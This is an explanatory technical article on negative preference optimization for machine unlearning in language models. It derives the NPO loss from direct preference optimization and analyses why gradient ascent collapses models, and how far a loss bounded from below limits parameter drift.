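# Negative preference optimization: the objective, and the argument that its bounded loss prevents collapse

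## Unlearning by gradient ascent, and why it destroys the model

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training examples' influence from a model. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand the deletion of their personal data. A language model can repeat a memorized phone number or a passage from a copyrighted book long after someone has deleted the original file. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an unlearning method for language models, called NPO, to replace gradient ascent, an older and simpler method that tends to wreck the model while removing the memorized data. The paper argues that NPO should be safer because its loss cannot fall below a fixed value and because its updates for each example shrink as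 the model forgets that example. How much either property helps depends on what goes wrong under gradient ascent.

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before unlearning. The model being trained, π_θ, starts out identical to π_ref, and unlearning updates its parameters θ. The goal is to match the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining would solve the problem exactly, but for a large language model it takes far too much compute to repeat for every deletion request.

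Matching the retrained model takes more than a high error on the forget set. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) applied several unlearning methods to a small handwritten-digit classifier and brought each network to the same forget-set loss as the retrained model. The networks could still behave very differently from one another and from the retrained model.

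A language model builds an answer y to a question x one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y_1|x) × π_θ(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π_θ(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. Even if a model has nearly memorized a 50-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only about 0.005. The logarithm is easier to work with because it turns the product into a sum over tokens.

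### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x), on each example. Gradient ascent (GA) raises it on the forget set. Written as something to minimize, the GA loss is

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

and its gradient is the average of ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), which is the training gradient with its sign flipped. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought the method to language models in this form. They made GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters forget 200-token passages from their training data, and found little or no damage on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. Some scores even rose. The damage became substantial when they tried to forget many passages at once, though forgetting them in successive chunks reduced it. They also had a definition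 of "done": a passage counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced text it had never seen. The GA loss itself contains no such criterion.

The method is usually justified as a reversal of training. The reference model was trained by descending the loss on both sets, so ascending it on the forget set should roughly undo that set's contribution and leave a model close to the retrained one. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives some support for this by proving that a single ascent step of carefully chosen size unlearns successfully in linear classifiers and small two-layer networks. In the linear case, the resulting model is also close to the retrained one.

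The idea that ascent reverses the original training gets weaker over many steps. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects it because training a large network is path-dependent. Ascent also lacks a suitable stopping point. In descent, an example's loss reaches its minimum when the model gives the right answer a probability of one. Ascent pushes that probability toward zero, but a model retrained without the example would still give the answer some probability. Even a model with no training data about a person can guess the form of an answer and some of its words. In *TOFU*, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how much Llama-2-7B's word choices overlapped with the correct answers. The model scored 0.36 out of 1 before it was fine-tuned on those authors and 0.98 afterward.

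*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) takes this objection furthest. If the forget set is a random sample of the data, the retrained model does about as well on it as on fresh test data, so a method that keeps worsening performance on the forget set soon moves away from the retrained model it is meant to match. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The few that seemed to work depended on choosing the learning rate and stopping time with hindsight. Deletion requests to a language model usually concern one person or one book, which is far from a random sample, so the argument applies with less force, but the lack of a stopping point remains a problem.

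### Catastrophic collapse

If gradient ascent keeps running, the model soon loses its general ability, even on questions unrelated to the forget set, and its answers turn into repeated words or gibberish. Zhang and colleagues named this catastrophic collapse. Before collapsing, the model briefly becomes more similar to the retrained model, then loses that similarity. In one sample that Maini and colleagues printed, produced after two passes through the forget set, an answer about an invented author's literary career trails off into "running running running".

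That sample came from a variant of GA with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. A more common safeguard adds a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, to the forget loss to preserve the model's ability. Maini and colleagues found that access to retain data helps, but they still saw gibberish after two passes. The problem also occurs in newer models. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), Qwen-7B still gave about 87% of the planted answers after 100 steps of gradient ascent, and none from 400 steps on.

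### The missing floor and the constant push

Papers on unlearning attribute the model's collapse to two properties of the GA loss, often without separating them. The first is that the loss has no lower bound, since log π_θ(y|x) goes to minus infinity as π_θ(y|x) goes to zero. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho et al., 2024) traces the method's instability to this property, as do *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026). The second is that the gradient does not fade once the model has forgotten an example.

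A lower bound limits the values that the loss can take, whereas the gradient determines how far each step moves the model. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) give two separate reasons for leaving plain gradient ascent out of a comparison of fourteen methods. The first is that its loss is unbounded below and has no stationary point. The second is that its pressure on the correct token stays the same size however improbable that token has become.

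A small classifier is enough to show the constant push. Take K classes, an input vector x and one parameter vector θ_k for each class. The model gives class k the score z_k = θ_k·x, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Let c be the true class of a forget example, and write p for its probability p_c. The GA loss on this example is log p = z_c − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Its gradient with respect to the true class's parameters is

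∇_{θ_c} log p = (1 − p) x

and with respect to any other class's parameters it is −p_k x. Once the model has forgotten the example, p is close to zero and the gradient on θ_c is close to x itself. A descent step of size η then subtracts about ηx from θ_c, which lowers the true class's score by about η‖x‖². The next step does the same again, and so does the one after it. Zhang and colleagues explain collapse by this calculation, and they also prove, for a logistic model, that the drift away from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps.

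A language model also ends in a softmax, over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and Cha and colleagues derive the same factor 1 − p for the correct token's logit. But its logits come from parameters that all the model's answers share, so an update that no longer causes any forgetting still changes weights that it needs for everything else.

Each descent step also raises every competing token's score in proportion to the probability it already has, so the leading competitor pulls further ahead of the rest. By Cha and colleagues' own formula, most of the increase goes to whichever wrong token is already most probable, though they criticize GA for spreading its effort over the whole vocabulary. Over many steps this could well concentrate the model's output on a handful of tokens, which would fit the repetitive text.

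In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) the culprit looks more alarming. There the gradient appears in terms of the probability itself. By the chain rule, ∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p, and the factor 1/p, under the name "inverse confidence", takes the blame for excessive unlearning. This factor does explode as p goes to zero. But ∇p shrinks at the same rate. For the softmax classifier ∇_{θ_c} p = p(1 − p) x, and so

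(1/p) × p(1 − p) x = (1 − p) x

which is the gradient from before. Inverse confidence is the constant push, written in probabilities instead of logits. The numbers for a single example, as its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, show how the two factors offset each other:

| p | GA loss, log p | 1/p | Size of ∇p, as a multiple of ‖x‖ | Size of ∇ log p, as a multiple of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
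| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

From top to bottom, 1/p grows 900-fold, but the parameter gradient grows only about tenfold and levels off just below ‖x‖. GA's step size is therefore bounded. The steps are smallest at the start, when the model has the most to forget, and reach full size only when it has almost completely forgotten the answer.

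With two classes, one ascent step lowers the log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2η‖x‖²(1 − p). If 2η‖x‖² is 0.1, the probability takes about 100 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, another 31 to reach 0.1, 25 more to reach 0.01 and 23 more to reach 0.001. Every further tenfold drop takes another 23 steps, and each of those steps moves the parameters by almost the same distance. In ordinary training, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient toward zero as p approaches one, so learning on that example slows down by itself. Flipping the sign of the gradient removes this slowdown, which is another reason to doubt that ascent is training in reverse.

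### TOFU and its two scores

Much of the evidence on how unlearning methods behave in real language models comes from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for the field. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only learn about them from fine-tuning on these pairs. Producing the retrained model therefore takes little compute, since it needs only a second fine-tuning run, without the forget set. The three standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 authors, with 40, 200 or 400 questions).

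Model utility measures what should survive. It covers three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set the model gets three scores between zero and one. The first is the probability it gives the correct answer, adjusted for length or, on the two real-world sets, taken relative to a few wrong options. The next is ROUGE, the word overlap between its own answer and the correct one. The last derives from the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

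truth ratio = (average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers) / (length-adjusted probability of a paraphrase of the correct answer)

A low ratio means that the model assigns more probability to the true answer than to false ones, so for utility the score is one minus the ratio, or zero if the ratio exceeds one. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which small values dominate. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth drops to 0.01, the ordinary mean is still 0.71, but the harmonic mean is 0.08. A utility near zero therefore means that at least one ability has failed, but not necessarily all of them.

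Forget quality measures how close the unlearned model is to the retrained one. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two models' distributions of truth ratios on the forget set using the largest gap between their cumulative curves. A tiny value means the two models are easy to tell apart, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

Passing that threshold only means that the test found no clear difference, and differences are harder to detect in small samples. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, the largest gap between the curves can reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues sampled, the limit is about 0.11, so a pass on the 10% task is much stronger evidence than a pass on the 1% task. A model can fail because its truth ratios have moved beyond those of the retrained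 model, as well as because they have not moved far enough, so gradient ascent can improve forget quality for a few steps and then reduce it again if it continues.

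## Deriving the loss from direct preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived their replacement for gradient ascent from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has judged one answer better than the other. An example in the forget set is like half of such a pair, with an answer the model should avoid but no better one. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the term for the better answer from the DPO loss.

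### Direct preference optimization

Before DPO, learning from preferences usually took two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y), to people's choices between answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximize: average of r(x, y) over the model's own answers − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

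The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers that π_θ generates, of the log-ratio

R(y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

which records how far an answer's log-probability has moved since training began. R starts at zero and reaches −2.3 when the answer has become ten times less probable. The positive constant β sets the price of moving.

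This problem has an exact solution. For a single question, the quantity to maximize equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π*)

where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore π*, and the best attainable value is β log Z(x). The formula is hard to use directly, because the sum in Z(x) runs over every text the model could write.

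Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the sum. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Read in this direction, any language model is the optimal model for some reward, and its log-ratios reveal that reward up to a term that depends only on the question. The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

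P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Both answers belong to the same question, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss, the negative log-likelihood of the choices that people made:

L_DPO(θ) = average over the pairs of −log σ(βR(y_w) − βR(y_l))

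A question with only three possible answers shows the cancellation in numbers. Let β be 1 and give the answers these rewards:

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | π* | Log-ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

Here Z is 2.79 and log Z is 1.03. Each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.03, so the log-ratios of any two answers differ by the same amount as their rewards. Someone who knows the log-ratios can therefore predict every choice between two answers without knowing Z.

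### Deleting the preferred answer

In unlearning, each forget example supplies a y_l and nothing supplies a y_w. Zhang and colleagues write the DPO loss with an extra factor of 1/β in front, ignore the y_w term, and double the result. This gives the NPO loss, which has two equivalent forms:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(−βR(y))

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)

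The two forms are equal because −log σ(−t) = log(1 + e^t), and because exp(βR) is the probability ratio raised to the power β. The first form shows how the loss derives from DPO, and the second makes it easier to see that training makes the ratio small.

The factor 2/β sets the size of the first step. The derivative of log(1 + e^(βR)) with respect to R is βσ(βR), which equals β/2 at the start, where R is zero. Multiplying by 2/β makes it 1, so NPO's first gradient is the same as gradient ascent's for any β. As β goes to zero, the later gradients match too. With β at 0.1, the first gradient would be 20 times smaller without the factor. The factor does not change where the loss has its minimum, but once a retain loss is added, it sets the balance between forgetting and preserving.

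### An opponent with a log-ratio of zero

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives its loss from a model of how people choose between two answers. NPO drops the preferred answer from that loss. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* describes this step as heuristic, and a short calculation supports that description. The reward of the forget answer is βR(y) + β log Z(x). DPO subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, which cancels β log Z(x). With only one answer, the term doesn't cancel, and NPO simply omits it.

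Setting R(y_w) to zero in the DPO loss gives −log σ(−βR(y_l)), which is the NPO loss apart from the constant in front. NPO is therefore DPO with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability stays fixed at its value under the reference model. Nobody observed such a comparison, so the loss is not the likelihood of any data. It is also not obvious that people would reject the forget-set answer if asked, since these answers are often correct and a person would probably prefer one to a wrong answer.

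The difference has a practical side. When people disagree about a pair, DPO has a finite best fit: if 70% of them prefer y_w, the loss is lowest where βR(y_w) − βR(y_l) equals log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In NPO the forget answer loses every comparison by construction, so a lower R always fits better. (DPO has the same problem with pairs on which everyone agrees.)

Still, zero is a more reasonable reward for the imaginary opponent than it first appears. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward in the table would change neither the choices nor the optimal model. The absolute level is therefore a convention. Rafailov and colleagues show that, among all rewards that differ only by a term for the question, DPO's log-ratios correspond to the one for which Z(x) = 1. Under that convention, β log Z(x) is zero and βR is the whole reward. They also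 interpret β log Z(x) as the "soft value" of the reference model, a kind of average reward over its answers that gives more weight to high rewards. In the three-answer example it is 1.03, while the plain average is 0.7. The imaginary opponent is then an answer whose reward is somewhat above the reference model's average.

A log-ratio of zero has a similar interpretation that doesn't involve rewards. The average of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers from the reference model is the sum of π_θ(y|x) over all the answers that π_ref can give, which is 1 throughout training. An answer with a log-ratio of zero therefore has a ratio equal to this average, and NPO pushes the forget answer's ratio below it. This makes zero a natural value for the missing term, though it is still chosen by convention rather than measured.

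Some further support comes from *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which trains on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Write r_w and r_l for βR(y_w) and βR(y_l). The paper proves that the loss

−log σ(r_w − δ) − log σ(−(r_l − δ))

is an upper bound on the DPO loss for any shift δ. At δ = 0 its second half is the NPO term. The bound follows from multiplying out: the exponential of the two-part loss is (1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)), which exceeds the exponential of the DPO loss, 1 + e^(r_l − r_w), by e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l). So a zero baseline is a legitimate way to split a comparison into two separate judgments.

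But the guarantee holds only when both halves are included. Suppose training lowers r_l to −5 and, as a side effect, lowers r_w to −8. The NPO term is then only 0.007, while the DPO loss is 3.05, because the model has moved further from the good answer than from the bad one. The thumbs-up half, which NPO omits, would have increased. The same paper also proves that the bound is tightest when δ lies midway between r_w and r_l. This midpoint is generally not zero, and it can't be computed from unlearning data, which supply only r_l.

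### Other baselines for the rejected answer

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, had already removed the need for pairs. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, learns from single answers that carry a label of desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory the idea that people judge an outcome relative to a reference point. In DPO that reference point is the other answer in the pair. KTO replaces it with z_0 = KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the average log-ratio of the model's own answers, and for an undesirable answer the loss is, up to a constant factor,

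σ(βR(y) − βz_0)

Sampling from the model during training is slow, so the method estimates z_0 by pairing questions in a batch with answers to other questions, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through the estimate, so it changes the size of an update but adds no term to the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that keeps NPO's logarithm and changes only the baseline, giving the loss −(2/β) log σ(βz_0 − βR(y)). How far this departs from NPO depends on how much the model has changed. If a model removes an answer of probability q and spreads that probability over the other answers in proportion to what they already had, the KL divergence is −log(1 − q). For a 50-token answer with a probability of 0.005, the divergence is also about 0.005, which is close to zero. For a short answer that the model gives 90% of the time, it is 2.3,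 or 0.23 after multiplication by a β of 0.1. The two losses differ mainly when the model changes far more than forgetting requires. The KL baseline then rises and shrinks the updates further.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured what the baseline contributes in ordinary preference training. When they fixed z_0 at zero, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. When they replaced the sigmoid with its logarithm, as DPO and NPO do, the scores fell by 11.0 and 9.4 points. These runs also trained on desirable answers, so they are weak evidence about a loss with only negative examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also allow z_0 = 0 when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the desirable answers, since the divergence then stays small. Unlearning resembles that case because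 the reference model has trained on the retain set.

In *Negating Negatives*, which Zhang and colleagues cite as concurrent work, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) introduced distributional dispreference optimization (D²O). They wanted to make models less harmful without relying on preferred answers, since they had found that many of those in existing datasets were toxic. They first dropped y_w from the DPO loss and got log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β), which is the NPO loss without its constant factor. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they rejected this loss, arguing that minimizing the probability of bad answers leads to "catastrophic unlearning".

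The ten baselines in their main comparison include gradient ascent but not this loss, so their objection is based on the general effects of pushing probabilities down. Zhang and colleagues argue for the same formula based on how its gradient changes as the probability falls, which the objection does not address.

D²O replaces the missing preferred answer with answers that the model writes itself. It compares the rejected answer's log-ratio with the average log-ratio of K such answers (11 in the experiments), which come from the model at different stages of training. Unlike KTO's baseline, this average carries a gradient, so training raises the probability of the self-written answers while lowering that of the rejected one. The method requires generating text throughout training.

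| Loss | What the rejected answer competes with | Does training raise the competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The log-ratio of a preferred answer | Yes |
| D²O | The average log-ratio of self-written answers | Yes |
| KTO | An estimate of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | No |
| NPO | Zero | No |

These baselines can be numerically close. The average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π_θ) over the reference model's answers and KL(π_θ‖π_ref) over the current model's, so NPO's baseline of zero always lies between the two. In the three-answer example, with π* as the current model, the two averages are −0.33 and 0.32. The last column of the table shows a larger difference.

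### No answer to aim for

The DPO gradient has one part that raises the probability of y_w and another that lowers the probability of y_l. Deleting y_w removes the first part, so the model affects the NPO loss only through the probabilities it gives the forget answers. Suppose three models give the same probability to the original answer to a forget question about where an invented author was born. One names another plausible city, the second replies "I don't know", and the third repeats a single word. All three have the same NPO loss on this question, although only the first resembles a retrained model and the third has collapsed.

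Where the probability goes instead depends on which wrong tokens were already likely, how the update changes weights that other answers share, and whether a retain loss pulls in another direction. The outcome need not be arbitrary. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that NPO specifies only what a model should avoid, yet the paper's probes of models during training gave positive scores throughout. The paper takes this as evidence that NPO still shapes a stable target.

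Someone must choose the preferred answer, which is difficult. Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO with "I don't know" and similar replies as y_w. These replies give the model something definite to say, but a retrained model would often guess, so they are the wrong target if the goal is to match retraining. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, instead uses counterfactual reasoning and answers as the preferred responses. In each round, it pairs these fixed counterfactuals with the current model's responses to the forget questions, which it treats as rejected. It also drops the reference model from the preference loss, because that model may still encode the association that training should remove.

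## What a loss bounded from below does and does not guarantee

The NPO loss gives the model no answer to aim for, but it does have a floor. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write that a loss bounded from below "helps prevent catastrophic collapse", and they list the shrinking gradient as a separate benefit. The argument from the floor has three steps:

1. GA's loss can fall without limit, so training never runs out of loss to remove.
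2. NPO's loss cannot fall below zero.
3. Therefore training on NPO's loss cannot run away.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, although *Unlearners Can Lie* disputes step 2. It approximates the NPO loss by −(1/β) log π_θ(y|x) once the answer has become much less probable than under the reference model, and concludes that NPO inherits GA's unbounded growth. But when the ratio π_θ/π_ref is small, log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β) is close to (π_θ/π_ref)^β, which goes to zero as the ratio shrinks. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 13.9 to 1.9 when an answer becomes ten billion times less probable than under the reference model, while the approximation gives at least 230.

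Step 3 is the weak step because "run away" could refer to the loss, the gradient, the parameters or the damage to the model. The lower bound directly limits only the loss. GA's gradient levels off as the answer becomes improbable, so it doesn't run away even without a lower bound on the loss. The parameters and the damage matter more, and the bound limits them much less than the argument implies.

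### A floor that training never reaches

The NPO loss on an example is zero only if π_θ(y|x) is zero, and a softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly zero. The loss therefore has no minimizer at finite parameter values, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

In the softmax classifier from the discussion of gradient ascent, NPO's gradient on the true class's parameters is W(1 − p)x, where W is the positive weight that multiplies GA's gradient. No finite parameters make this zero, so NPO, like GA, has no stationary point in this classifier. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO also sends the scores of a logistic model to infinity, though logarithmically rather than linearly as GA does. They consider some divergence "perhaps unavoidable" because unlearning has to undo earlier optimization.

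Other losses with a floor can stop training. If GA's loss were cut off at −10, giving max(log π_θ(y|x), −10), it would reach the floor once the answer's probability fell to about 0.00005, and the gradient would be zero from then on. This loss has both a floor and a stopping point, while NPO has only a floor, so the two properties are separate. A cutoff has its own problems, such as where to put it.

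### How far the parameters can move

The floor still proves something about the parameters. The cleanest setting is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so t = 100 could be 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. By the chain rule, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient:

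dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

*From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (2022) uses this identity to show that a nonnegative loss must converge to some limit. It also limits how much gradient the model can experience. At the start of unlearning every log-ratio is zero, so the NPO loss is (2/β) log 2 for any model and any forget set. Integrating the identity up to time T gives

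∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L‖² dt = L(0) − L(T) ≤ (2/β) log 2

Under gradient flow the parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, so the distance they travel is the integral of ‖∇L‖ without the square. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality relates the two integrals, and the net displacement is at most the distance traveled:

‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖ ≤ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L‖ dt ≤ √T × √(∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L‖² dt) ≤ √(2T log 2/β)

For β = 0.1 and T = 100 the bound is √1386, or about 37. Nothing in the derivation depends on the architecture, so it holds for any differentiable model under gradient flow, including a language model. (It does not carry over directly to optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient.)

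When the parameters move at speed v, the loss falls by v² per unit of time. With β = 0.1, the loss starts 13.9 above its floor, so the parameters can move at speed 1 for at most 13.9 units of time. A loss bounded from below therefore rules out a gradient that pushes with constant strength forever. The gradient has to fade on average, whatever W is.

For GA, the same calculation bounds the displacement by √(T × loss removed), but GA can remove loss without limit. If its gradient keeps a length of 1, it removes T units of loss in time T. The bound is then √(T × T) = T, which again allows linear drift.

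The square-root bound does little to limit how far NPO can move early in training. NPO's first gradient equals that of gradient ascent (GA). If GA moves at speed 1, the bound falls below the distance GA travels only after t = 13.9 with β = 0.1, or t = 139 with β = 0.01. With the smaller β, the bound at t = 100 is 118, while GA would have travelled 100.

### Finite steps and finite journeys

Real training takes finite steps, and a large step can overshoot a region of low loss and raise the loss. The calculation therefore also needs the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L_s times the distance moved. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the discrete version in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*. If the learning rate η is at most 1/L_s, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², so the squared gradient norms have a finite sum when the loss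 has a floor. Repeating the Cauchy-Schwarz step with T = η × (number of steps) bounds the displacement for NPO by √(4T log 2/β), which is about 53 in the example above.

A bounded loss is not necessarily smooth, although *CUNO* (2026), a method for unlearning in graph data, derives the smoothness of the NPO loss from its "bounded structure". For example, sin(θ²) stays between −1 and 1, but it oscillates faster as θ grows, so its slope has no upper limit. The NPO loss is smooth if log π_θ has bounded slope and curvature. Under the same conditions, GA's loss is also smooth, since it is the average of log π_θ.

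A lower bound on the loss also doesn't guarantee that the parameters travel a finite total distance. Huang and colleagues avoid ascent by training a model to memorize the forget set more strongly and then extrapolating its parameters in the opposite direction. To prove that the memorization stage converges, they add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ½‖∇L‖² to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. NPO violates this condition as an answer's probability goes to zero. In a linear classifier, the gradient and the gap then both shrink in proportion to (π_θ/π_ref)^β. The squared gradient therefore shrinks faster than the gap, and no fixed positive multiple satisfies the condition.

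A weaker condition would be enough for a finite path. *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* bounds the path length with an inequality of the form

‖∇L‖ ≥ c(L − L_∞)^a, with a < 1

where L_∞ is the limiting loss. The path is then no longer than (L(0) − L_∞)^(1−a)/(c(1 − a)), however long training runs. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), whose stability proof uses a similar inequality, stresses that the inequality controls the total distance traveled and not merely the decrease of the loss. NPO just misses the requirement. For an input of length 1, its gradient in the tail is about β times its remaining loss, which corresponds to a = 1. At that value the bound becomes infinite, and so does the path: each halving of the remaining loss takes another (log 2)/β of distance, about 6.9 for β = 0.1, and there is always another halving to go.

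### With a retain loss

Most practical runs minimize the NPO loss plus λ times a retain loss, where λ is a positive weight. The retain loss is an average of −log π_θ(y|x), so it cannot be negative either, and the same derivation applies to the sum. If L_R(0) is the retain loss at the start, the displacement is at most

√(T × ((2/β) log 2 + λL_R(0)))

With λ = 1, a starting retain loss of 1, and β and T as before, the bound rises from 37 to 39.

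The lower bound also gives a limited guarantee about ability. Under gradient flow the total loss never rises, and the NPO term can fall by at most its starting value, so the retain loss can rise by at most (2 log 2)/(βλ). For β = 0.1 and λ = 1 this is 13.9, enough to make a typical retained answer about a million times less probable. Over a 50-token answer, that lowers each token's probability by about a quarter, which is noticeable but hardly a collapse. If the software averages the retain loss over tokens but sums the NPO log-ratio over the whole answer, the limit becomes 13.9 per token. This offers no protection, because guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 per token. In either case, the guarantee covers only the average loss over the retain set.

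GA with a retain loss has no general bound of this kind, because the forget term can decrease without limit and so offset any increase in the retain loss. In particular cases, the retain loss can still keep GA from diverging. If the two sets share so much that forgetting one answer makes a retained answer improbable at the same rate, then with a large enough λ, further forgetting no longer lowers the total loss.

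### Slow drift without a floor

The loss's lower bound guarantees that drift is slower than linear, but this doesn't show that the bound explains NPO's slow drift. A simple model helps separate the effect of the bound from that of the gradient. Let the parameters move along a line, let s be their distance from the reference model, and suppose that log π_θ(y|x) = −s, with π_ref(y|x) = 1. This approximates the softmax classifier with an input of length 1 after the answer has become improbable, when each unit of movement lowers the answer's log-probability by about one unit. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at a speed equal to the rate at which the loss falls as s grows.

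Consider the loss −log(1 − log π_θ), which here equals −log(1 + s). It has no floor, since log(1 + s) grows forever. But its gradient is 1/(1 + s), and solving ds/dt = 1/(1 + s) gives

s = √(1 + 2t) − 1

The drift grows only like the square root of time. A floor is therefore not necessary for slow drift.

For comparison, the probability π_θ can itself serve as the loss. It lies between 0 and 1, and here it equals e^(−s). Its gradient shrinks exponentially as s increases, so s grows logarithmically with time, following s = log(1 + t).

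The floor alone does not explain the logarithmic drift, because the loss 1/(1 − log π_θ) also lies between 0 and 1 but gives drift that grows far faster than a logarithm in the long run. In this model the loss equals 1/(1 + s) and its gradient is 1/(1 + s)², so the drift is (1 + 3t)^(1/3) − 1. Raising the same loss to a small power a keeps it between 0 and 1 and makes the drift grow like t^(1/(2+a)), which approaches the square root as a goes to zero. So boundedness alone does not guarantee drift as slow as t^p for any p below one half.

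For NPO the speed is 2/(1 + e^(βs)), and the exact solution satisfies s + (e^(βs) − 1)/β = 2t. For large t, s is close to (1/β) log(2βt).

| Loss | Bounded below? | Size of gradient at distance s | Drift at t = 100 | Drift at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log π_θ (GA) | No | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −log(1 − log π_θ) | No | 1/(1 + s) | 13.2 | 140 |
| 1/(1 − log π_θ) | Yes | 1/(1 + s)² | 5.7 | 30.1 |
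| π_θ | Yes | e^(−s) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | Yes | 2/(1 + e^(0.1s)) | 29.0 | 76.0 |

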